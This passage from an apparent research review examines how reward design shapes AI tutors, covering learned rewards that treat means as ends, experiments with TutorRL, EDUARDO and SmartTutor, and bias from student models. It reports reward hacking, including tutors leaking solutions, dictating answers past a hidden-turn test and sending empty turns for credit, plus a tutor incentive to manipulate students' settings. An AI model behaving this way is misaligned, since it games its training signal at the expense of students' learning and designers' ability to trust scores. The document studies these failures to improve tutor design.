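Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of outcome o. The impact of o on another outcome x is how much o changes the expected value from x. Suppose understanding fractions is worth 100 points to a student and not understanding them is worth 0. Practice raises her chance of understanding from 20% to 60%, so its impact is 40 points. If practice is tedious and has an intrinsic value of −1, its total value is 39 points.

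Once she understands fractions, more practice has no impact and its value drops to −1. A tutor that had stored only the value of 39 for practice would keep assigning it, while one that had stored her reason for practising would stop. The second tutor could also predict that she would welcome a better textbook, even if she had never expressed a preference about textbooks. De Font-Reaulx is mainly interested in such predictions, because people care about far more outcomes than they get to choose between.

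De Font-Reaulx's hierarchy runs from means to ends, so it differs from Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires about desires. The student can practise in order to understand without having an opinion about her own motives. A complete utility function could also avoid the mistake about practice by assigning different utilities to practising before and after she understands. But it would still lack the explanation that lets a tutor extend the student's values to new cases. De Font-Reaulx thinks reinforcement learning already has the tools to represent this, because a system can combine a reward with a model of what causes what. He objects to treating the total value of an outcome as if it were the reward.

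### How a reward can turn means into ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use a decision process with three states and two actions, "move" and "stay", to show how much damage that confusion can do. The version below keeps their structure, but the tutoring story and figures are invented.

The tutor starts in ordinary lessons, which have a reward of 0. If it chooses to move, there is a 1% chance at each step that a new topic is ready and the student begins practising it with hints. Practice has a reward of −1 because it is tedious. The tutor can then keep the student practising or move them on to working alone, which has a reward of 103. After one step of working alone, the student returns to ordinary lessons until the next topic is ready.

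The goal is to maximize the average reward per step over the long run. The best policy always moves. A cycle then takes 102 steps on average, with 100 in ordinary lessons, one in practice and one working alone. The total reward is 103 − 1 = 102, so the average is 1. The worst policy keeps the student in practice forever, for an average of −1.

The long-run value of a state includes the rewards that the tutor can expect after it. If ordinary lessons have a value of 0, practice has a value of 100, because it saves an average wait of 100 steps and each step is worth 1 on average. Working alone has a value of 102. Practice is therefore almost as valuable as the goal it leads to, even though it is unpleasant in itself.

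Suppose a designer learns the reward from people's comparisons. Each person sees two possible next steps from the same state and picks the better one. Marklund and colleagues assume that people take the future into account, so their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with each state's long-run value V as its score. The standard learning method treats the score as the immediate reward and fits a reward r̂ for each state to the choices. With unlimited data, the fit matches every choice probability only if the differences in r̂ equal the differences in V. The method therefore assigns practice a reward 100 points higher than ordinary lessons, even though people chose practice only for what comes next.

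A tutor trained on r̂ can now collect 100 points per step by staying in practice. Moving on would earn 102 once and then nothing for about 100 steps, averaging roughly 2 per step. So the tutor stays, and the student never works alone. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens in their example whenever the final goal's reward is above a threshold. With a 1% chance of moving, that threshold is only about 1.01.

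The learned reward doesn't have to be this far off. Marklund and colleagues also study mixtures of the true reward and the value:

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)r+\beta V$$

where β is the share of value in the mixture. The table shows the result when β is 5%.

| State | True reward | Long-run value | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lessons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Practice with hints | −1 | 100 | 4.05 |
| Working alone | 103 | 102 | 102.95 |

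Although the mixture looks almost the same as the true reward, staying in practice earns 4.05 per step under the mixture, while the full cycle earns about 1.05. The tutor therefore picks the policy with the lowest possible true reward. Any β above about 2% has the same effect in this example. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for their three states, in which any fixed minimum share of value, however small, leads the tutor to the worst policy if the final reward is large enough and the chance of leaving ordinary lessons is small enough.

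The proof that a learned reward equals value assumes unlimited data and comparisons of single steps from a shared starting state, which together must link all the states. The proof of severe misalignment also assumes that people judge each state as if the best possible policy would follow it. A teacher who suspected that the tutor would never leave practice would rate practice much lower. With longer comparisons, the learner recovers some mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their neat definition of a mixture probably won't hold in real settings, and their theorem about small mixtures covers only the three-state example.

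Marklund and colleagues point to a real case of similar behaviour. In 2018 Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* had to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward gave points for reaching the top rung, so the agent stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its reward comes from comparisons of professional sessions, in which asking a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a sensible first step. Because a cured patient stops coming, the therapist might earn more reward by repeating that first step forever. A tutor meant to help students until they no longer need it has the same problem.

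The danger arises only when a tutor collects the reward repeatedly, as it would over a long course. In the common language-model set-up described in the background section, each answer gets one score and what follows has no effect on training. There, a teacher who rates a hint by its expected effect on learning may be giving the designer the right information.

A different reward can also remove the incentive to stay in practice. If the tutor's reward is how much worse each action is than the best one available, moving on from practice earns 0 and staying earns −2 in the example. Marklund and colleagues note that this reward, called the optimal advantage, preserves the best policies when it is exact, though Knox and colleagues found that agents did poorly in several environments with learned approximations of it. The result is therefore strong evidence that learning a reward from choices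 can go badly wrong, but not that no reward would be right, since the example starts from a true reward that ranks the policies correctly.

### Written principles and the scores made from them

A designer could also state higher-order values in words. For example, the designer could write, "If the student has said she wants to become independent, don't give her the answer until she has made a real attempt, even if she asks for it." This instruction specifies which of the student's wishes takes priority, when, and with what exception.

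Constitutional AI, a training method from 2022, uses written principles. In the part that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, a language model criticises and revises its own answers, then trains on the revisions, all without a score. In the reinforcement learning stage, a model compares pairs of answers in light of a principle, and its choices train a reward model. The principle then reaches the learner as a number, as the judge models' verdicts did in the penalty λ.

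A reward score doesn't record the reason for the judgment behind it. Suppose tutors are meant to avoid giving answers away. One tutor kindly gives the answer, another withholds it with a long lecture about effort, and both get 6 out of 10. The training algorithm treats the two replies as equally good, although the first breaks the principle and the second follows it clumsily. If there are several principles, the score also determines how much of one can be traded for another, even if the designer meant one to take strict priority.

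Some of the principle can survive, however. The judge can read the student's stated goal and the whole conversation before scoring, so the score can depend on her reflective wishes and on whether she has made an attempt. Over many varied cases, the tutor may learn a pattern close to the original sentence, especially since a language model has already learned much about words like "independent". Developers can also keep the sentence in the tutor's instructions after training, where teachers can read it and object to it more easily than they could with a reward model's parameters.

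How well a reward reflects a principle depends on the judge applying it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubted that language models could reliably apply principles to subtle moral questions or correct their own reasoning. They wrote in 2024 about models that developers have since replaced, so their evidence is a weak guide to how well current models would do. A better judge would make fewer mistakes in applying the principle, but the learner would still receive its verdict without the reasons.

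### Putting the student's judgement into the state

A defender of reward can reply that the designer only has to give the system more information, without adding a new kind of quantity. The state could include what the student said in September about not wanting answers, how many attempts she has made tonight, and what she thinks the next morning of the tutor's help. The reward could then be high when the tutor acts on her considered judgement and low when it gives in to her craving.

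This is largely correct as a claim about what a reward can express. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that something like promise-keeping is hard to reward because the state leaves out history. If the student's wish is clear and stable, a designer can write a reward for respecting it.

The reply works less well when the student's judgement can change. In January she may say that she now wants quick answers because she has decided to concentrate on music. The designer has to decide whether her values have really changed or she is tired and making an excuse. Adding both this statement and her earlier one to the state doesn't settle which should count.

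The tutor may also be able to influence the judgement its reward depends on. Suppose the student can choose between a "coach me" setting and a "tell me" setting, each with its own standard of success. Coaching is difficult and gives the tutor an average reward of 0.6 per turn, while telling gives it 0.95. A tutor that maximizes its total reward over a year does better if the student switches to "tell me", so it has a reason to make coaching unpleasant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a context manipulation incentive.

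They suggest a system that ranks outcomes only when the sequence of settings is the same, and has no preference between different sequences. A single return can't represent this, because any two totals can be compared. They admit that nobody knows how to build such a system at scale, and that carefully balancing the rewards across settings might work instead. In the example, a designer could adjust the two settings to give the same average reward. That would remove the incentive only while the averages stayed equal for each student, which would be hard to guarantee.

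### Values that the reward doesn't name

Another reply is that a system can acquire a value without a reward for it. Silver and colleagues argued that a squirrel pursuing food would develop memory and social skills. A tutor trained to improve long-term results might similarly come to protect a student's independence.

Training can produce aims that the reward doesn't mention. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, review experiments on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. In the game CoinRun, agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents skilfully avoided the obstacles but ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In another experiment, agents trained to open chests with keys in an environment with twice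 as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, they still collected every key, although half were useless. They had learned to pursue keys as an end in themselves, although nobody had written that goal into the reward.

Pierucci and colleagues also discuss evidence that language models' preferences become more consistent as the models get larger. Some of those preferences are unwelcome, such as valuing the model's own well-being above that of some humans. Consistency therefore doesn't show that a model has acquired the values its designers hoped for.

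These results make it plausible that a tutor could learn to respect a student's higher-order values from a reward that doesn't include them. But a designer has little reason to count on this, because several aims can earn the same reward during training and lead to different behavior later. EDUARDO, for instance, lost its habit of fading support during training. Even with a longer-term reward, a designer would need to check what the tutor did when helping a student become independent no longer raised its score.

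## Does a better-measured reward solve the problem? Evidence from tutoring

Many of the failures described so far could come from poor measurement alone. A tutor may give away answers because its designer tested learning badly, and it may stop reducing its support because the test came too soon. If so, these failures should disappear as the tests improve, and a designer could safely build the reward on one good measure of learning. If they persist under a good test, the designer must want something that learning scores don't capture.

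Before language-model tutors became common, Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill warned in *Where's the Reward?* (2019) that a misaligned reward can make tutoring counterproductive, according to Olukola and Rahimi's *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Olukola and Rahimi add that the field has mostly treated the choice of reward as a matter of design, not safety. Three recent projects allow some comparison between weaker and stronger measures, though all of them rely on simulated students.

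### A reward for solving the problem

TutorRL is the tutor from the background section that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained with the penalty λ. The simulated student writes eight final answers with the conversation still in front of it, and the solve rate is the share that are correct. A language model then judges the dialogue, twice for leaked solutions and twice for teaching style, which covers faults such as long messages or a tutor that does most of the talking. The reward is

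$$r = r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda\,(1-r_{\text{ped}})$$

where r_sol is the solve rate and r_ped is 1 if all four verdicts are favourable and 0 otherwise.

The effect of the penalty λ depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose a student who copies the solution always gets the problem right, while a student given good hints solves an easy problem 60% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time (the figures are invented). With λ at 0.5, the reward for giving the solution away is 0.5 on both problems, while the reward for hints is 0.6 on the easy one and 0.2 on the hard one. A tutor that maximised this reward would give hints on the easy problem and the solution to the hard one. Once λ reaches 1, the reward for giving the solution away is zero or less.

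Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained six tutors, each with a different penalty. A judge from a different model family then checked them for leaks on 500 new problems.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (points) | Dialogues with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
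| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, training roughly tripled the leak rate, and the measured benefit to the student also tripled. The score rose because the tutor was doing the student's work, which is a clear case of reward hacking.

The penalty reduces leaks, but not steadily. The tutor with λ at 1.0 did worse on both measures than the tutors with λ at 0.75 and 1.25, so it isn't on the Pareto front that the project set out to trace. Each setting has only one result, so some of this variation is probably chance. When λ is 1 or more, leaking no longer increases the tutor's total reward, so the remaining leaks must have another cause. The training judge may have missed them, or the tutor may not have finished learning to avoid them.

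Another gap is that neither set of instructions tells the judges to check the maths. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present one dialogue as an example of good guidance. In the problem being discussed, someone means to press the squaring key on a calculator but presses the square-root key by mistake and gets 9. The number entered must have been 81, so the correct answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor, trained with λ at 0.75, leads the student to 81, says that 81 is the correct answer, and adds that "we're not giving the answer away". It gave away a wrong answer in a dialogue that reads like patient teaching. The solve rate should catch a mistake like this.

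Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge the larger weakness in their measure, writing that a true test of learning would come later and require the student to transfer what they had learned.

### Hiding the tutor's words

Macina and Sachan, who also worked on TutorRL, worked with Kapur on a harder test for EDUARDO. After a dialogue about one problem, the simulated student has to solve a variant of it. If the dialogue was about the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, for example, the test might ask for the sum of the prime factors of 34,034. A language model wrote the variants, and the researchers kept only those for which the model got the same answer when it solved them again from scratch. The finished set has 8,671 pairs of problems.

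The test also hides the tutor's side of the earlier conversation from the student, replacing each of the tutor's turns with the word "hidden". The tutor can therefore raise the score only by getting the student to write something useful in its own turns.

The student attempts each variant 16 times without any tutoring and 16 times after the dialogue. The two success rates give the gain Δ, the share of the remaining gap that the student closes. If the student does worse after the dialogue, Δ is simply the drop in the success rate. The full reward is

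$$R=\begin{cases}\Delta\cdot e & \text{if the dialogue passes both gates and } \Delta>0\\ \Delta & \text{if the dialogue passes both gates and } \Delta\le 0\\ -0.2 & \text{if the dialogue fails either gate}\end{cases}$$

The factor e discounts gains from long-winded tutoring. The tutor can use up to 150 tokens (short pieces of text) in each visible turn without a discount. If every turn is twice that long, the gain counts for half as much. The tutor's private reasoning has a similar allowance.

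The gates are pass-or-fail checks by a language model, which votes three times on each. One checks for factual correctness, and the other checks whether the tutor handed over the solution. When a student's success rate rises from 25% to 40%, the tutor receives a reward of 0.2 if the dialogue passes and −0.2 if it fails.

The two gates have nine rules in total, so the designers still had to write down a good deal of what they wanted. A dialogue fails the handover gate if the tutor states the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or lays out the whole solution path. The correctness gate also rejects dialogues with heavy formatting or repeated phrases, and those in which the tutor asks the student to repeat the tutor's words or makes no attempt to teach.

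Even a pass-or-fail gate doesn't rule out any behavior absolutely. A tutor that behaves well but lowers a student's success rate from 50% to 20% earns −0.3, less than the −0.2 for handing over the solution. Macina and colleagues argue that the gates don't need to be balanced against the gain, because giving away the solution no longer raises the gain. They used the same settings for four sizes of model.

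The new test gave tutors new ways to earn reward without teaching. During development, Macina and colleagues saw some tutors state the answer and ask the student to repeat it, which put the answer into the part of the conversation that the student could still see. Other tutors wrote turns with no content and got credit for progress the student made unaided. The researchers looked for such behaviour by reading conversations and using a separate judge. The rule against dictation also targets the first behaviour.

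The definition of a handover also matters. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model that TutorRL started from handed over solutions in 29.3% of dialogues in the earlier study and 92.9% in the EDUARDO study, where TutorRL's own rate was 82.8%. The same model played the student in both studies, but the prompts and judges differed. Any reward that penalises handovers therefore depends on where someone draws the line between a strong hint and a solution.

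### The same gain with twice the handovers

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Macina and colleagues retrained their smallest tutor, with 4 billion parameters, leaving out one part each time.

| Version | Gain on the variant | Solution handed over | Preferred to the human teacher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tested on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
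| Tutor's words visible in the test | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

The last column comes from an automatic scorer that compared the tutor's replies with those of human teachers at the same point in real dialogues. The 13% in the bottom row is unreliable because 27% of the tutor's turns in that version reached the student empty, and an empty turn can't give anything away.

Without the gates, the tutor handed over the solution in 61% of dialogues, about twice as often as with them. The simulated student learned about as much either way, since the difference between gains of 0.23 and 0.25 is well within the margin of error. Macina and colleagues conclude that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". The better test had removed the reward for handing over the solution but did not discourage it.

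The gain is also generally poor at separating good tutors from bad ones. TutorRL gave away solutions in 83% of dialogues and its untrained starting model did so in 93%, yet they still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the best tutor in the study. Much of the gain seems to come from the student's own attempts at the first problem, whatever the tutor does.

This looks like strong evidence that a better measure isn't enough, but the test may still measure learning badly. The simulated student's parameters never change, so all it "learns" is the text it can see during the test. A child who copies a solution might do worse a week later than one who works it out. If so, a delayed test with real children would penalise handovers, and the gates would be unnecessary.

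On the other reading, teachers object to handovers for reasons that a perfect test of learning would still miss. They may think students should do their own work even when copying teaches them just as much. The experiment can't distinguish these readings because it doesn't show how much a person would learn from a tutor without gates.

On either reading, the result is evidence against relying on a single measure of learning, not against scalar rewards as such. EDUARDO's training is still reward-only, because the gates and the gain feed into the same number. The experiment was small, with one training run for each version.

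The gates didn't eliminate handovers either. The 27-billion-parameter version of EDUARDO handed over the solution in 9% of dialogues, the same rate as before training. The 14-billion-parameter version improved from 98% to 32%. The designers set the same penalty for breaking a rule in both versions, but the two broke it at quite different rates.

### What the tutor learned to do

Macina and colleagues also classified each turn by the 27-billion-parameter tutor as one of 13 teaching moves. They used a plain prompt both before and after training, so the comparison shows what training changed.

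| Teaching move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Asking guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Pushing for justification | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Affirming the student | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The tutor explained less and supplied fewer answers, as expected, because the gates penalise both. The reward includes no term for pushing the student to justify its reasoning, yet the tutor more than doubled its use of questions that do this, such as asking for the key difference between two sequences. The test hides the tutor's words, so a tutor benefits from making the student write out its reasoning. Here a better measure produced better teaching without anyone specifying the behaviour.

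The reward may not fully explain this teaching move. During training, the tutor's instructions also included a sentence stating that students remember best what they work out and put into their own words. The sentence doesn't name a teaching move, but it suggests this one. Training a tutor with the same reward but without that sentence could separate the two influences.

The share of turns in which the tutor assigned independent work fell to zero, so the loss of fading described in the background section was complete. This looks like a failure of measurement, because the reward doesn't count anything that happens after a single problem ends.

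Encouragement stayed rare because the reward neither favours nor penalises social and emotional moves. If a student felt more confident, the tutor would get no reward for it unless the confidence also improved the student's next answer. Macina and colleagues suggest adding further objectives.

Written instructions did more than reward training to make a model push students to reason rigorously. On the TutorMoments benchmark, which scores this from 0 to 1, training raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score from 0.31 to 0.44, while showing the untrained model the scoring criteria raised it to 0.60. Training did better on scaffolding, or supporting the student's own work in steps, scoring 0.96 against 0.90 for the instructions. So a model may already be able to teach in ways that the reward doesn't bring out. However, this comparison used simulated students and an automatic judge, and the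 instructions described exactly what the judge scored.

### When encouragement pays better than teaching

Olukola and Rahimi deliberately put a poor measure into the reward. Their simulated tutor, SmartTutor, teaches 27 Python programming concepts. At each step it chooses one of eight moves, such as giving a hint, explaining something in detail or setting a challenge. It is a contextual bandit, a type of learner that considers only the immediate reward of each move.

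The simulation has four conditions:

- Under the engagement reward, the tutor earns points when the simulated student becomes more engaged.
- Under the mastery reward, it earns points when the student's mastery of a concept rises.
- Under the weighted sum, engagement has a weight of 0.3, mastery 0.5, and a measure of whether the move suits the student 0.2.
- The constrained tutor has the same weighted sum as its reward, but a filter limits its moves.

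Each of the four conditions has 30 sessions of 150 steps, divided equally among struggling, average and advanced learners. The total is 120 sessions and 18,000 steps.

The filter in the constrained condition blocks each topic until the student has reached a set level on its prerequisites, and it requires an average "cognitive demand" of at least 0.4 over any ten moves. Olukola and Rahimi assign each move a demand, from 0 for encouragement to 1 for a challenge.

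| Result | Engagement | Mastery | Weighted sum | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent on encouragement | 25.8% | 1.9% | 32.6% | 12.2% |
| Periods with too little demand | 70.8% | 39.1% | 58.0% | 5.8% |
| Periods with too little progress | 53.8% | 25.0% | 51.7% | 21.4% |
| Severity index | 0.645 | 0.105 | 0.317 | 0.102 |

The tutor with the weighted sum chose encouragement in nearly a third of its steps, although mastery had the largest weight. To explain this, Olukola and Rahimi point out that encouragement raises engagement by up to 0.8, which contributes 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to the reward. But this calculation omits the scale factors they describe elsewhere, which multiply engagement by 3 and mastery by 100. They also say that a typical teaching move raises mastery by about 0.01. With the scale factors included, the contributions are

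$$\text{encouragement: } 0.3\times 3\times 0.8=0.72\qquad\qquad \text{teaching: } 0.5\times 100\times 0.01=0.50$$

So encouragement earns more reward than a typical teaching move, ignoring any engagement that teaching produces and the smaller suitability term. The real gap was probably wider. The mastery-only tutor earned a total reward of 47.5 per session, or about 0.32 per step, which corresponds to a rise in mastery of only 0.003. At that rate, teaching would contribute 0.16 to the weighted sum.

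The designer's weights were therefore a misleading guide to what the tutor would prioritize. The weight on mastery was 1.7 times the weight on engagement. For an ordinary teaching move to earn as much reward as encouragement, that ratio would have had to be 2.4 if each move raised mastery by 0.01, or 7.5 if each move raised it by 0.003. The experiment shows that one weighted sum failed, but other weights might have prevented much of the problem, and Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge that they tested only one set.

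The arithmetic doesn't explain why this tutor chose encouragement more often than the one rewarded for engagement alone. Olukola and Rahimi treat this as perhaps their most notable finding, but they report no statistical test of the difference. Their results varied widely between runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Reading the severity index

The severity index combines high reward with bad behaviour:

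$$\text{index}=\frac{V}{V_{\max}}\times\sqrt{\frac{v_1^2+v_2^2+v_3^2}{3}}$$

V is the tutor's total reward, V_max is the highest total in any condition, and the three v terms are the rates at which the tutor makes too little progress, demands too little, or lets engagement run ahead of mastery. For the weighted sum, 0.524 × 0.606 gives 0.317. For the constrained tutor, 0.433 × 0.237 gives about 0.102.

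One of the index's three rates measures a demand that the filter directly enforces, so the index favours the constrained tutor in that respect. The share of periods with too little progress also fell, from 51.7% to 21.4%. The filter doesn't control this, so the fall is better evidence that the constraints improved teaching.

The mastery-only tutor scored 0.105, which was not statistically significantly different from the constrained tutor's score, and its students learned about as much. Removing the bad proxy from the reward therefore worked nearly as well as keeping it and adding constraints, which supports the view that measurement is the main problem.

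However, the comparison is flawed because the index divides total mastery points by total engagement points, which have different units. If Olukola and Rahimi had multiplied mastery by 200 instead of 100, the mastery-only tutor would have had the same optimal policy, but its index would have doubled to about 0.21. The separate rates are easier to interpret than the index.

In the simulation, explanations made up about two thirds of the mastery-only tutor's moves, and the tutor fell below the demand floor in 39.1% of periods. Whether this is a failure depends on why active work matters. If it matters only because students learn more from it, the tutor's behaviour was not a failure, since explanations worked in this simulation. But a school may want students to practise thinking for themselves, which the mastery score does not measure.

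Olukola and Rahimi's averages suggest that the weighted-sum tutor's students learned less than the constrained tutor's, although they say that the students learned no less and that only the tutor's behaviour was worse. Mean mastery rose by 0.012 for average learners under the weighted sum and by 0.017 under the constraints, with similar gaps for the other two groups. In the table of statistical tests, the labels of the mastery-only and weighted-sum conditions seem to be swapped. With ten runs for each type of learner, the gaps are suggestive but not conclusive.

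The constraints also have weaknesses. Four challenges and six encouragements average a demand of exactly 0.4, so a tutor could pass the filter while spending most of its time on encouragement, which teaches nothing. When Olukola and Rahimi removed the demand floor, some tutors repeated a single move for almost the whole session, and the index rose to 0.264. When they removed only the prerequisite rule, the index rose to 0.240, and demand was too low in 60.4% of periods, which is odd because the demand floor was supposed to still be in force.

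Above all, Olukola and Rahimi designed the simulation so that encouragement has the largest effect on engagement but adds nothing to mastery. They describe this as a worst case and note that encouragement may help struggling students persist. The mastery reward is also computed directly from the simulated student's mastery, which no real tutor can observe directly. The experiment shows how a tutor can exploit a bad proxy, but not how often encouragement would fail to improve learning in real students.

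### What trials with real students could settle

Few researchers have measured whether language-model tutors teach people. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) examined 88 studies published up to August 2026. Ten measured learning in human students, and only one met their strict standard for testing transfer or delayed retention. They point out that many of the other studies had different aims, such as building student simulators, so the low count isn't a failure rate.

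The evidence from studies with students is mixed but encouraging. Adak and colleagues conclude that these tutors can improve learning when the help is well structured and students engage with it. They describe a five-month high-school deployment by Chung and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning chose the order of practice problems for some students. Those students did better on an unassisted final exam than students given a fixed order. So reinforcement learning can help real students, at least when it chooses exercises and doesn't write everything the tutor says.

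Studies of real students also show that engagement can be a poor proxy for learning. In one study, students who used a tutor called Ruffle&Riley were more engaged than those who read the material, but did not learn significantly more in the short term. Adak and colleagues also cite research in which immediate success and lasting learning diverged. A tutor rewarded for engagement or immediate success could therefore learn to increase that measure without helping students learn more.

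Simulated students are another weak point. According to Adak and colleagues, comparisons have found that simulated students make different mistakes from real learners and learn differently. Teachers have also noticed that simulated students are unrealistically attentive. A simulator that sounds like a child may still respond to a hint or a full solution in ways a real child would not.

To address the question that the EDUARDO experiment left open, researchers could randomly assign students to the full version of EDUARDO or the version without gates, then test them on new problems a day later and a month later, with no tutor available. If students who used the ungated version learned less, that would mean the simulated test had missed a real harm from handovers, and better measurement would be at least part of the solution. If both groups learned equally well, anyone who still objected to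 handovers would need a reason other than learning.

A similar trial could vary how often a tutor encourages students. If encouragement kept them working and raised their later scores, a long-term measure of learning would already reward it. If it only made lessons more pleasant, the school would have to decide how much that was worth, which it couldn't work out from test scores. To study fading, researchers would need to follow students for longer and record how often they asked for help when they could have managed alone.

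It is easier to use trials with real students to check a reward than to supply one. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation takes about 400 students in each group. A typical EDUARDO training run uses 25,600 dialogues, each followed by 16 independent attempts at the same test problem. A real student can't attempt a problem 16 times as if it were new each time. For now, designers of tutors like this one will probably have to train them on a simulated measure and use real students to find out where that measure is wrong.

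## Does demographic bias come from the reward? Evidence from tutoring

A trial can show that a tutor works on average without showing who benefits. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested adaptive practice in the five-month Python course mentioned earlier, at ten Taipei high schools. Among the 770 randomly assigned students they analysed, the adaptive group scored an average of 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam. The average would have been the same if half of that group had gained 0.3 standard deviations and the other half nothing.

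A tutor shows demographic bias when it teaches some students less well because of a characteristic such as gender, first language or family income. The reward is an obvious possible cause, since maximising an average gives a small group little influence, but bias can also have several other sources.

| Where bias can enter | Example | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The average in the reward | The tutor learns the style of hint that suits most students | Simulations |
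| The student model | The tutor overestimates what slow learners know and moves on too soon | Simulations |
| Exploration | The tutor meets too few members of a small group to learn what helps them | Simulations, some using real homework data |
| The judge | The judge prefers short replies, but some students need longer ones | Indirect |
| The simulated student | The tutor practises only with a student who reads fluently | Indirect |
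| The base model | The tutor starts with habits from its earlier training | An audit of five tutors |

The average, the judge and the simulated student all affect the number the tutor receives as its reward. A poor student model, exploration or the base model can harm a group even if the reward is exactly what the designer wants.

### When the student model is wrong

The most widely known form of knowledge tracing treats each skill as either mastered or not. It describes a student with four probabilities: that the student knows the skill at the start, learns it from one exercise, guesses correctly without knowing it, or slips despite knowing it. The program keeps an estimate p that the student has mastered the skill. After a right answer, it updates p in two steps:

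$$p' = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)g}\qquad\qquad p_{\text{next}} = p' + (1-p')\,\ell$$

Here, s is the chance of a slip, g the chance of a lucky guess and ℓ the chance of learning from the exercise. The first step allows for a lucky guess, and the second for the student having just learned the skill. A common policy sets exercises on a skill until p reaches 0.95 and then moves on.

The assumed speed of learning can change how much practice a student gets. In an invented example, p starts at 0.2, the chance of a guess is 20%, the chance of a slip is 10%, and the student gets two exercises right. If the program assumes a 40% chance of learning from each exercise, p reaches 0.95 and the practice stops. If it assumes 5%, p reaches only 0.86 and the student gets another exercise. A slow learner whose program assumes fast learning will therefore tend to get too little practice.

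Doroudi and Brunskill studied this problem in 2019 with simulated slow and fast learners. Later simulations extended the comparison to 400 students, half slow and half fast, with up to 20 skills. The results for 20 skills were as follows.

| Student model | Slow learners: skills mastered | Slow learners: exercises | Fast learners: skills mastered | Fast learners: exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
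| Assumes slow learning | 97.6% | 493 | 99.9% | 184 |
| Assumes fast learning | 64.2% | 289 | 97.2% | 121 |
| Fitted to both groups together | 94.5% | 467 | 99.7% | 170 |
| Adapts to each student | 96.7% | 493 | 96.7% | 120 |

The policy that assumed fast learning left slow learners with more than a third of the skills unlearned. The policy that assumed slow learning gave fast learners about 63 more exercises each than they needed, roughly 50% too many. The adaptive model starts with an uncertain estimate of whether a student is a fast or slow learner and updates it after each answer. That takes time, so with only one skill to teach, it still gave fast learners about 8 exercises, compared with 6 under the model that assumed fast learning.

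Checking that a student model is equally accurate for every group may not reveal the problem. Another simulation used a model with an AUC of 0.67 for each of two groups. AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, is the chance that the model gave a higher probability of success to a question a student got right than to one a student got wrong. The resulting policy taught one group 29% of the skills and the other 75%, with about three exercises per skill for each group.

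When each group had the correct model, both groups learned 96% of the skills. The first group needed about 15 exercises per skill and the second about 5. But the two correct models had different AUCs, 0.74 and 0.67, so a designer who insisted on equal accuracy would have rejected them and kept the harmful model.

In these simulations, the harm comes from a wrong estimate of what students know, not from the reward. The aim is to teach every skill in as few exercises as possible, which is reasonable for slow and fast learners alike. However, a reward could include the same error if it were based on estimated mastery. The tutor would then receive nearly the maximum reward for slow learners who had mastered only 64% of the skills.

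Better information about students should help. Chung and colleagues point out that students rarely write a correct Python program at the first attempt, often because of a typing error, so a model that used only whether first answers were right or wrong would estimate that students never learn. Their system estimates each student's starting level, learning speed and highest attainable level, partly from a language model's rating of the student's conversations with the chatbot. This rating could introduce a new bias if the language model rated less fluent writers lower even when they understood the code equally well.

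### Small groups pay more for exploration

A tutoring program that learns from real students has to try lessons that may not work. Li, Yee and colleagues (2023), in *Getting too personal(ized)*, simulated a program that chooses one of two versions of a lesson for each new student and observes whether the student succeeds. The program keeps a range of plausible success rates for each version, draws one rate at random from each range, and picks the version with the higher rate. As results come in, the ranges narrow and the program chooses the worse version less often.

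In one scenario, the majority and the minority need different versions. Version A works for 40% of the majority and 60% of the minority, and version B does the reverse. If the minority makes up 10% of students, the average success rates are

$$\text{A: } 0.9\times0.4+0.1\times0.6=0.42\qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.9\times0.6+0.1\times0.4=0.58$$

A program that isn't given students' group membership learns to choose version B more often. Over 250 students, it gave minority students the version that works better for them only 15% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This harm does come from maximising an average, but only because the program lacks information about the students.

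Telling the program which group each student belonged to raised the figure to 57%. The figure was still low because the program was used with only about 25 minority students, too few for it to learn quickly what helped them. When the program also received four irrelevant characteristics, the figure fell to just under half, no better than the coin toss.

Personalisation can also do harm when it isn't needed. If version B is best for everyone, a program that treats the groups separately has to learn this once for each group, and it takes longer to learn it for the smaller one. In scenarios like this, giving the program student characteristics lowered the share of students who got the best version by five or six percentage points. When the groups needed different versions, it raised the share by 27 points.

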